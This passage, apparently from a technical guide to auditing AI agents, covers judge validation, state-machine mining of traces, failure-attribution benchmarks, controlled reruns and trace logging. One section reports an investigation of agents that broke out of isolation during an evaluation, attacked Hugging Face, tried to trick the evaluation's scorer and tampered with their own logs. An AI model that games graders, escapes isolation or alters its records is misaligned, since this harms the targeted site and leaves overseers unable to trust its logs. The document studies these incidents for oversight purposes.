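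Dubois and colleagues suggest Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for measuring agreement among more than two raters. They consider one careful person enough for objective facts, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but want several for matters of judgement. Low agreement usually means the definition is ambiguous. Raters can also make the same mistake, so high agreement does not prove the labels right.

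### Checking a judge against human labels

Suppose a judge model looks for ignored failures in the supplier runs. The department draws 200 runs at random, and a person labels them without seeing the judge's answers. The invented results form a confusion matrix:

| | Person: ignored failure | Person: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: ignored failure | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Judge: none | 4 | 172 | 176 |
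| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the person on 188 runs, an accuracy of 94%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Two other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really contain an ignored failure, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the judge finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The F1 score combines them:

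$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

Whether recall or precision matters more depends on the purpose. An analyst looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, needs high recall and can check the false alarms by hand. An analyst measuring how common a behaviour is must account for both missed cases and false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues' judges were better suited to the first use. GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty airline tasks with a precision of 66%, but counting its flags would put the share of faulty tasks at 70%, compared with 50% by the researchers' count.

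Twenty real cases are also very few. Finding 16 of them is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The department's choice of runs to label also affects the recall it measures. Ignored failures are rare, so it may prefer to label 100 flagged runs and 100 unflagged ones. Dubois and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling to make sure every category is covered. With the same judge, about 67 of the flagged runs and 2 of the unflagged ones would contain an ignored failure. Recall would seem to be 67 out of 69, or 97%, though the judge still misses one ignored failure in five. The 100 unflagged runs represent 88% of all runs, so the department has to give the misses among them more weight when it calculates recall.

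### Recovering a state machine from many runs

A judge usually reads one transcript at a time. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) combines many runs into a finite state machine, a map of states and the moves between them. A program first reduces each message to a label for its activity, typically the tool's name. The twelve public datasets used in the paper had only 6 to 42 different labels each, so the maps stay small.

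Suppose the supplier agent has made 100 runs, of which 90 followed the order of run A and 10 the order of run B. The method has three steps:

1. It arranges all the sequences in a tree. The tree splits after the owners check, where 90 runs go on to the sanctions search and 10 go straight to the bank check.
2. It merges all points in the tree that the agent reached by the same activity. The bank check appears on both branches, and the two become a single state. The result has one state for each of the seven activities, plus a start.
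3. It deletes any move that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of a state.

The finished map is a single line from the register check to the decision, with a shortcut from the owners step to the bank step that skips the sanctions searches. A manager could use the map to spot the missing searches without reading a transcript.

The map also gives the probability of each move. If activity $a$ followed state $q$ in $C(q,a)$ cases, and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ different activities, the estimate is

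$$\hat{P}(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a) + 1}{\sum_{a'} C(q,a') + |\mathcal{A}|}$$

Adding 1 to each count gives unseen moves a nonzero probability. After the owners check, the bank check has a probability of 11/107, or about 10%. The surprise of a move is $-\log_2 \hat{P}$, which is 3.3 bits for the bank check and 0.2 bits for the sanctions search.

To predict failures, Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on these surprise values and on statistics for each state, such as the number of visits and the error rate. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On new runs, the classifier reached 0.94 for a telecoms customer-service benchmark and 0.80 for SWE-agent, a coding agent. Much of this performance may be possible without the map, because in a like-for-like comparison on SWE-agent, features from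 the map gave 0.81 and ordinary statistics of the sequence gave 0.79.

Predicting failure early is harder. A simple monitor that flagged SWE-agent runs after about a third of their steps had a slightly lower F1 than flagging every run would have had. The monitor's F1 was 0.904, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 96%, while flagging every run would have reached 0.914 because 84% of the runs failed. At about the same point in a run, features from the map predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.66, which is slightly better than guessing.

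The main limitation for an auditor is that merging discards some of a run's history. Once a run reaches the bank state, the map no longer shows whether it searched the sanctions list, so an auditor cannot use the map to test the rule that a search must come before approval. When Cho and colleagues deleted one activity from real sequences, the machines rejected 61% to 98% of the altered sequences, depending on the dataset, compared with at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. The machines therefore detect omitted steps, the supplier agent's typical error, least well.

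The map also describes what the agent does, which may differ from what it should do. If the agent had skipped the sanctions search only once, the third step would have deleted the shortcut, and that run would have stood out for not fitting the map. After ten omissions, the shortcut counts as a normal route. The labels also usually contain only tool names, so a search for "Vargas" looks the same as one for "Varga".

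Cho and colleagues also suggest that the scaffold and tools shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. The maps built separately for each of the four models support this, since they shared most of their moves. A classifier trained on one model's runs also worked fairly well on another's, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.88 on the same model. Cho and colleagues base their claim on a single map built from all four models' runs, which fitted each model perfectly, but this is weak evidence because a map will almost always fit the runs it was built from.

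### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The largest published case of log analysis concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

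The investigators first planned to stay two days and had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. They returned twice, and each return substantially changed their report. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some they already had. In total they examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

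To check how complete this material was, they sampled 100 random messages and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but most transcripts had gaps, so the recorded share was only a little over 90%. The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the examined transcripts, so the findings also depend on how well the logs were protected.

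The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the action times and warn of small errors. Such errors matter little for a chart of messages per hour, but more for determining which of two agents acted first.

They also used an automated classifier to sort the messages by topic. It was especially unreliable at distinguishing direct attempts to trick the evaluation's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. Merging makes the counts more reliable, but readers can no longer tell how much of the activity was aimed at the logs.

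Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model usage. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only part of it, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its reasons look better than they were. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. They think a careful person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but could not have read so much in six days.

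Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover" from logs on a code sandbox the attacker had used. The wording leaves open how many other actions there were. The safety guardrails of commercial models also got in the way of analysing the attack, so the investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own servers, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

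Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already convinced that their task was impossible, in which case there was no solution to steal. Written reasoning does not always reflect an agent's actual reasoning, but the messages between agents support the same conclusion.

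OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement left out how training produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that they marked any redaction important to their conclusions.

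Before the investigation, METR had called for outside researchers to have much wider access in such cases, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*: complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models, and a way to search the training data. Wijk and colleagues had most of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own staff. They think impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. They could not test this by giving the same model only solvable tasks and checking whether it still cheated.

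## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

Wijk and colleagues looked for what made hundreds of agents cheat. A developer more often has a single failed run and wants to know which step to fix. Failure attribution means finding that step and, when several agents work together, the agent that took it.

The step where a problem becomes visible is often the wrong one to fix. Suppose the company register lists two firms called Halden Fittings, and the supplier agent picks the wrong firm in run E.

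| Step | Run E |
|---|---|
| 1 | Register: two matches, takes the second, which is active |
| 2 | Owners: Moen and Dahl |
| 3 | Sanctions, three names: no match |
| 4 | Bank: account in the name of Halden Fittings |
| 5 | Insurance: 11 months left |
| 6 | Credit: 41 |
| 7 | "Refuse. The credit score is below 60." |

The correct decision was to approve, since the right firm has a score of 71. Nothing looks odd until step 6, where the credit tool worked properly but the agent had given it the wrong firm's registration number. The agent had been using that number since step 1. In a fifty-step procedure, the same mistake could go unnoticed for forty steps.

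### Defining the decisive step

Most later work uses the definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, keep all earlier steps, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

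$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \iff Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t):\ \Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

In run E, correcting step 1 would make the agent check the right firm and approve it. Correcting only step 6, by requesting the right firm's credit score, would also lead to an approval, but the agent would still have searched the sanctions list for the wrong owners. Under the rule of taking the earliest mistake, the run went wrong at step 1.

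A weakness of the definition is that it assumes every step after the correction is also correct. Suppose the agent had first mistyped the firm's name, then noticed and retyped it. If the typo were corrected and every later step were right, the run would succeed, so the definition would count the harmless typo as decisive. People who label runs have to use judgement to exclude such cases.

Some failures need more than one correction. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a decisive set, the smallest group of steps whose correction would fix the failure.

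Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition. For them, the decisive step is the earliest one after which every possible continuation $\tau'$ fails:

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau_{\le t} \oplus \tau') = 1 \text{ for every continuation } \tau'\}$$

Here $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step *t*. In run E, the agent could still have gone back to the register after seeing the poor credit score, so failure became inevitable only at step 7. If a second agent was supposed to check the registration number and missed the mistake, Chen and colleagues would blame that agent. The two definitions can give different answers for the same run, which makes scores on the benchmarks built from them hard to compare.

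### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also created the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems had tried to answer questions that require research on the web or in files. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five specialised agents, and have up to 130 steps.

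Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each run, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and explained the mistake. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, partly because they sometimes had to visit the same websites as the agents to see whether the missing information was there.

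Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the mistakes in three ways:

- **Whole log at once:** the model reads the full log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

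They tested each method with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question. The table gives the percentage of correct attributions, first for the algorithm-generated runs and then for the hand-crafted system.

| Method | Agent, answer known | Agent, answer unknown | Step, answer known | Step, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 / 12.0 | 29.1 / 12.0 | 19.1 / 4.2 | 19.1 / 4.2 |
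| Whole log at once | 54.3 / 55.2 | 51.1 / 53.4 | 12.5 / 5.3 | 13.5 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 34.5 | 26.0 / 32.8 | 25.5 / 7.0 | 15.3 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 51.7 | 30.1 / 36.2 | 24.0 / 6.9 | 16.6 / 6.9 |

When GPT-4o was not given the answer, all three methods found the step less often than guessing would in the algorithm-generated runs. For the hand-crafted system, the best method found the step in 8.8% of runs, or about five, compared with two or three by guessing.

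Naming the agent that went wrong is easier than finding the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. The judge also doesn't have to find the exact moment of the mistake. If the agent that browses the web went wrong, several of its steps may show it, and the judge can identify the agent from any of them. A judge that read the whole log at once found the exact step in about 4% of the hand-crafted runs but came within five steps of it in 43%. The supplier agent works alone, so the only question for its runs is which step went wrong.

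Zhang and colleagues combined the two skills by having the model read the whole log to choose an agent, then go step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

### Better searches and newer models

Rafi and colleagues designed FALAT for cases like run E, where a step looks wrong only because an earlier one was. A language model does the work in five steps:

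1. From the question, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, it writes down how the task should have gone. It does not see the steps in between, so the agents' own reasoning cannot mislead it.
2. It summarises the log in blocks and flags suspicious steps.
3. It labels the links between flagged steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, introduce a new error, correct an old one or be unrelated. FALAT drops steps whose effects never reached the final answer.
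4. It keeps up to three candidates and judges whether correcting each would have led to the expected answer. The earliest candidate that passes is the provisional choice.
5. It compares this choice with the two steps on either side and may switch to one of them.

In run E, FALAT might flag the credit check first. It would then follow the link back to step 1, which supplied the registration number, and correctly attribute the error to that step.

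FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0% on the algorithm-generated runs, using the model MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on the hand-crafted runs, using DeepSeek V3.2. FALAT relies on the model to predict whether a correction would have saved the run, and never reruns the agents to test that prediction.

Newer models may make such elaborate searches less necessary. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked several models directly to find the step. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52.4% on the algorithm-generated runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39.3% on the hand-crafted ones. Judging by the percentages, they tested only about half of the runs (63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted), so a lead over FALAT could be chance. The models may also have seen the benchmark's published labels in training.

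In Zheng and colleagues' tests on the hand-crafted runs, the 2026 models found 25% to 39% of the mistakes, while the small open-weight models found at most 11% when prompted in the same way. These results are more encouraging than their conclusion that larger models alone will not solve the problem.

### Signals inside the model

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested whether small models detect the mistake without reporting it. They recorded a model's internal activations at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the steps labelled as mistakes. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best prompting method found 14.3% of the mistakes in the algorithm-generated runs, and the probe found 47.6%. On the hand-crafted runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

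They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not. The probe may have learned what mistakes in this dataset typically look like, rather than detecting knowledge the model already had.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, also use internal activations, but their method, SOAP, trains without step labels. It needs only a collection of runs that are known to have failed. Most steps in such runs are still ordinary, so a step that fits the collection's usual patterns poorly is suspicious. If $v_t$ is the vector of activations for step *t*, its score is

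$$S(s_t) = \frac{1}{q(v_t) + \epsilon}, \qquad q(v_t) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \langle v_t, V_c \rangle^2$$

The $V_c$ are directions that describe how steps in the collection vary, $C$ is a chosen range of these directions, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the step has little in common with the chosen directions.

In run E, the refusal at step 7 might well score higher than the choice of firm at step 1. SOAP therefore passes some of each later step's score back to the steps it depends on:

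$$\tilde{S}(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma\, \bar{S}_i$$

Here $\bar{S}_i$ is the average score of the steps after step *i*, weighted by how much attention the model pays to step *i* when it reads each of them. $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With Qwen3.5-9B and half of the runs used for testing, SOAP reached 47.6% on the algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% on the hand-crafted ones, compared with 39.2% and 33.3% without the adjustment. The adjustment therefore helped little on the long, hand-crafted runs, where one would expect late symptoms to be most misleading.

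SOAP also uses some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the labels of a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as the range $C$. The range matters a great deal. With all directions instead of the chosen range, the unadjusted score found only 12.2% of the mistakes in the algorithm-generated runs.

| Step accuracy on Who&When | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | Runs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
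| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | All |
| Step by step, GPT-4o, answer known | 25.5% | 7.0% | All |
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | All |
| FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% | All |
| Prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | About half |
| Prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | About half |
| Probe, Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.6% | 28.6% | About half |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | Half |

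### Fuller records

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote, but not the full input each agent received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably find the mistake from these logs. For example, an agent that uses a wrong date may have misread its input or received the wrong date from another agent, and its output looks the same either way.

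Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, with every agent's complete input and an environment in which the runs can continue. When they withheld parts of the records, a judge model that could look things up in the rest scored as follows. The metadata describe the task and the system's setup.

| What the judge could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
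|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The inputs affected step accuracy more than many of the refinements in search method did. When the judge could also rerun the system from a suspected step, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220.

Part of the remaining error may come from the labels. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement on the decisive step was only 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha), so careful people often disagree about it too. A judge can therefore name a defensible step and still be scored as wrong.

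### Whether long runs are harder to diagnose

Scores are lower on the hand-crafted runs, which average 52 steps, than on the algorithm-generated runs, which average 9. But the two groups come from different systems, and a random guess is also less likely to be right in a longer run. Relative to chance, FALAT does better on the hand-crafted runs, where its 29.1% is about 7 times the chance level, than on the algorithm-generated runs, where its 46.0% is about 2.4 times.

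Zhang and colleagues avoided the first problem by using only the hand-crafted runs and dividing them into five groups by length. All three of their methods got worse as runs grew longer, and step accuracy was close to zero in the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps. They do not give the chance level for each group, but it must also fall steeply, from roughly 10% for a ten-step run to 1% for a hundred-step one. The groups are also small. A method that finds the right step 5% of the time has a more than even chance of finding none in a dozen runs.

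The position of the mistake may matter more than the length of the run. In Magentic-One's runs in TraceElephant, the judge found 8% of the mistakes that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. An early mistake leaves more time for misleading symptoms to build up. But in the other two systems, the judge's accuracy hardly depended on position.

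Length therefore lowers the judges' raw scores, but these results don't show how much of the drop comes from anything other than having more steps to choose from. Testing this would require adding harmless steps to the same failed run and checking whether judges still find the mistake.

### CodeTracer

Coding agents pose an additional problem, because each scaffold stores its runs in a different format. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, built a system that handles this in three stages:

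1. **Extraction.** CodeTracer examines the folder that a run left behind and looks for a suitable parser in its collection. If it has none, it writes one and keeps it for later. The parser turns the run into a uniform list of actions, results and file changes.
2. **Tree building.** Steps that only look at something, such as reading a file, stay under the current state. A step that changes the code or the environment opens a new state below it. Each step gets a short summary.
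3. **Diagnosis.** A model uses the tree to find suspicious areas, opens individual steps in the full log, and names the stage responsible, the faulty steps and the evidence.

To test it, Li and colleagues labelled thousands of runs by working backwards from the failed test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led there. Two people independently labelled a 15% sample, and their agreement on the critical step was 0.73 (Cohen's kappa).

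GPT-5 found faulty steps with an F1 score of 18.8% from the raw logs and 48.0% with CodeTracer, which also used about half as many tokens. These scores are not comparable with the step accuracies above, since CodeTracer may name several steps and gets credit for each correct one. On the hardest tasks, which had longer runs, CodeTracer's F1 fell to 40.1%.

The tree accounts for about 19 points of the improvement. It would probably help less with the supplier agent, whose six checks only read information. The checks would all sit under a single state, so the tree would be as flat as the log.

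Li and colleagues then tested whether the diagnoses were useful. For each failed run, they gave the same model CodeTracer's diagnosis as a hint at the start and let it try again with the same budget. They call this reflective replay, but it is re-execution in the sense used here, because the agent generates everything anew. Success rates improved for every model.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the diagnosis. Every run in the test had failed, so some would have succeeded on a second attempt without any hint. Li and colleagues compare results "before and after" the hint, but do not make clear whether "before" refers to fresh attempts. As with Watson, a hint can also help even when it is wrong. A fair test would need one comparison group that gets no hint and another that gets a hint about the wrong step.

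### Why one successful rerun proves little

When a developer corrects a suspected step and the run then succeeds, the step may still not have been the cause of the failure, because agents vary from run to run. Suppose the developer gives the step a 30% chance of being the cause, and the corrected run would succeed 95% of the time if it is the cause and 60% of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, one success raises the probability that the step was the cause from 30% to only about 40%.

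A better test compares repeated continuations. The experimenter restores the run to the moment just before the suspected step, using a saved state, and continues it many times in two ways. One group keeps the original action at that step, and the other gets the corrected action. The agent generates all later steps afresh in both groups, with the same model, settings and tools. With $n$ continuations in each group, the estimated effect of correcting step *t* is

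$$\hat{\Delta}_t = \frac{\text{successes with the correction}}{n} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{n}$$

Suppose that 17 of 20 continuations of run E succeed with the right firm's number and 4 of 20 succeed with the wrong one, because the agent sometimes notices the mistake. The difference is 65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 40 to 90, which is strong evidence that step 1 mattered. If the counts were 14 and 11, the interval would run from about −15 to +45, and the test would not show whether step 1 mattered.

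The number of continuations needed per group depends on the two success rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$n \ge (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

At the usual 5% significance level, having an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% takes 36 continuations per group, while a rise from 50% to 65% takes 167.

The correction should contain only the new action, here a query with the right registration number, because an added explanation might give away the answer. A third group could receive a harmless change at the same step, such as the original query in a different format, to check whether the interruption alone has an effect. As in any rerun, the tools also have to answer queries that weren't in the original run.

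If no step is obviously wrong, the experimenter can continue the run from several points without correcting anything. Let $V_t$ be the share of continuations that succeed after the first *t* recorded steps. In run E, $V_0$ might be 70%, since the agent could still choose either firm, and $V_1$ would be 20%. If $V_t$ is much lower than $V_{t-1}$, step *t* was probably decisive. This measurable rate replaces the condition that every continuation fails, which no number of runs could confirm.

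Checking all fifty steps of a long run with 36 continuations each would take 1,800 continuations. Repeatedly halving the stretch that contains the drop in success rate means checking only about six steps, or 216 continuations. This works only if the success rate drops once and stays low. If the agent recovers and then makes another mistake, the search needs more measurements.

### Changing one part of the agent

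Researchers can use the same comparison to test a whole agent instead of a single step. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a program for auditing agents in an open-source scaffold. A researcher describes a complete baseline agent and conditions that each change one part of it, such as the model, the system prompt, the tools or the stored memories about the user. TRACE runs every condition repeatedly and records the full context before each model call. It can also randomise the order of the runs, so that a provider's update is less likely to affect one condition more than another.

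A researcher can also freeze the results a tool returns. Hagar did this with web searches to study how memories influence which sources six models cite when answering questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Over 3,000 trials, a memory that the user preferred a publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, though the effect varied considerably between models.

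The purchasing department could use this design to find out why its agent skips sanctions searches. One condition might reword check 3 in the prompt, and another might change the description of the sanctions tool. Detecting a fall in skipped searches from 10% to 2% would take about 135 runs per condition. Like any reruns, these would show how the agent generally behaves, not what happened in run B.

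If the department made both changes at once and the omissions stopped, it would not know which change had worked. It could find out by testing four conditions: each change alone, both together, and neither. This would also show whether one change helps only when combined with the other.

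## Recording a run so that others can check and replay it

All of these tests depend on what somebody saved while the agent was running. The judge in TraceElephant did much worse without the agents' inputs, and an organisation that never saved the inputs cannot get them back.

What a log has to hold depends on the questions people will ask about the run.

| Item in the log | Audit question it answers |
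|---|---|
| The exact context at each step | What information did the model have when it acted? |
| Model and scaffold versions | Which system made this decision, and does it still exist? |
| Sampling settings | How much might another run have differed? Did a token limit cut the output short? |
| Tool definitions | Which tools could the agent have used, and what descriptions of them did the model receive? |
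| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Did the agent search the sanctions list, for which names, and what did the tool return? |
| Snapshot of the environment | What did the register and the sanctions list contain at that moment? |
| Approvals | Who allowed the action, and what had that person seen? |
| The grader's input and verdict | Did the agent fail, or did the grader use an outdated answer key? |

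For step 3 of run A, the sanctions search, an entry with these items might look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "halden-A",
  "step": 3,
  "start": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z",
  "end": "2026-10-07T09:14:27Z",
  "scaffold": "vetting-agent 2.3.1",
  "model": {"requested": "model-x", "served": "model-x-2026-08-14"},
  "sampling": {"temperature": 0.3, "seed": 41, "max_tokens": 2000},
  "context_file": "halden-A-context-3",
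  "output_file": "halden-A-output-3",
  "tool_definitions_file": "vetting-tools-7",
  "call": {
    "tool": "sanctions_search",
    "arguments": {"names": ["Halden Fittings", "Varga", "Lind"]}
  },
  "result": {"status": "ok", "matches": []},
  "environment": {"sanctions_list": "edition of 2026-10-06"},
  "approval": null
}
```

The context, the model's full output and the tool definitions are long, so the entry only names the files that hold them. It lists two model names because a provider may use a specific version of a model when the request gives only a general name. The entry also records the edition of the sanctions list. If Lind is added to the list on 8 October, a search that day would find him, but the recorded edition shows that the agent could not have found him when it searched. The approval field is empty because a search needs no approval. At step 7, it would hold the name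 of the manager who signed off the decision.

### Traces, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Software engineers had a format for such records, called a trace, before agents existed. A trace consists of all the spans of one job. Each span records one operation, with its name, start time, end time and any number of attributes. Each span except the first also identifies its parent, the operation that started it. Run A's trace would have 14 spans: one for the whole run, seven for the model calls and six for the tool calls.

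OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for traces. Its semantic conventions define the names and meanings of trace attributes, so a program written for one agent's traces can also read another's. The conventions for generative AI are unfinished. In June 2026, the project moved them to a separate repository, where they can change without waiting for the main release cycle, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). On 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model traffic.

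OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, both from April 2026, specify which attributes an agent's trace must contain.

| Level | Examples of attributes |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required under certain conditions | Requested model, agent version, seed |
| Recommended | Model that actually responded, temperature, token counts, reason for stopping, tool name |
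| Opt-in | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions, tool arguments, tool results |

A trace contains the attributes in the last row only if someone switches them on. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions and messages by default, because they are often large and likely to contain sensitive information.

With these defaults, an auditor could still see that run B has no span for a sanctions search. But without the arguments, the auditor could not tell whether a run followed the rule that the search must include every owner. Nian and colleagues identified this problem.

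Even a missing span does not prove that the agent never called the tool. The software that produces the spans may not cover every tool, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for the missing calls by hand. Many organisations also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to measure response times, but it may not include the trace for a disputed supplier.

For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting only a reference in the span. Engineers can then monitor response times without access to the owners' names. The system should upload the content even for traces that sampling drops. The April version still listed a common format for the reference as future work.

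The agent and tool spans have no attributes for a human approval or a snapshot of the environment, so the purchasing department would have to add its own. A separate event can record a grader's score, label and explanation, according to Wang. The department should also record which version of the conventions each trace uses, because two agents may use different names for the same thing. Software that used the names from version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep them until the user opts in to the new ones.

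### Replaying a run and forking it from a saved step

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a program can continue. If the scaffold saves one at every step, a developer can replay the run up to any step and let the agent act afresh from there. This is called forking. One procedure covers replay, forking and re-execution, depending on the step *t* at which new generation begins:

```text
continue_run(log, t, change):
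    context = log.context[1]
    for k = 1, 2, 3, ...
        if k < t:                          (replay)
            if context differs from log.context[k]:
                stop and report step k
            output = log.output[k]
            result = log.result[k]
        else:                              (new generation)
            if k = t:
                restore log.environment[k]
                apply change, if any
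            output = model(context)
            result = run the tool call in output, if any
            save context, output and result in a new log
        if output contains no tool call:
            return output
        context = context + output + result
```

Run B has six steps. Setting *t* = 7 replays the whole run without calling the model, and setting *t* = 1 re-executes it from the start. With *t* = 3, the model has the register entry and the owners' names and has to choose its next action again. Twenty such forks would show how often the model skips the sanctions search from that point. The change could be a new wording of check 3.

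Comparing contexts during replay guards against changes in the scaffold. If a new version assembles the context differently, the replay stops because the old outputs were generated from a different input.

DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility*, the documentation of a commercial product for long-running programs, describes the same operations. The software saves the outcome of every step, and a fork restarts the program from a completed step. DBOS presents this as a way to rerun a faulty step under the exact conditions that caused the fault. The model does receive the same input, but its output may differ. In the documentation's example, a developer corrects the prompt, reruns the failed step and sees it succeed, but the step could have succeeded by chance rather than because of the correction.

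The scaffold should save each tool call before executing it and the result afterwards. Suppose the agent can make payments and the program crashes after saving a call but before saving its result. The log then contains a call without a result, and whoever restarts the run knows to ask the bank whether the payment went through. If the scaffold saved only completed steps, the log would not show the payment and the agent might pay twice.

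### What prevents a replay or a fork

Replay needs only the log, while a fork needs a working model, tools and environment.

| What has happened since the run | Replay | Fork or re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retired the model | Works | Impossible, because a different model makes it a different agent |
| A website or database changed | Works | The tools return new data unless someone froze the old data |
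| The agent sent an email or a payment | Works, because no tool runs | Repeats the action unless a test copy replaces the real service |
| The scaffold summarised or deleted part of the context | Works only if the log holds the shortened version | Works only if the log holds the shortened version |

For the first row, an organisation with its own servers can keep the model's weights. Customers of a hosted model cannot, so they should finish any experiments before the provider withdraws the model.

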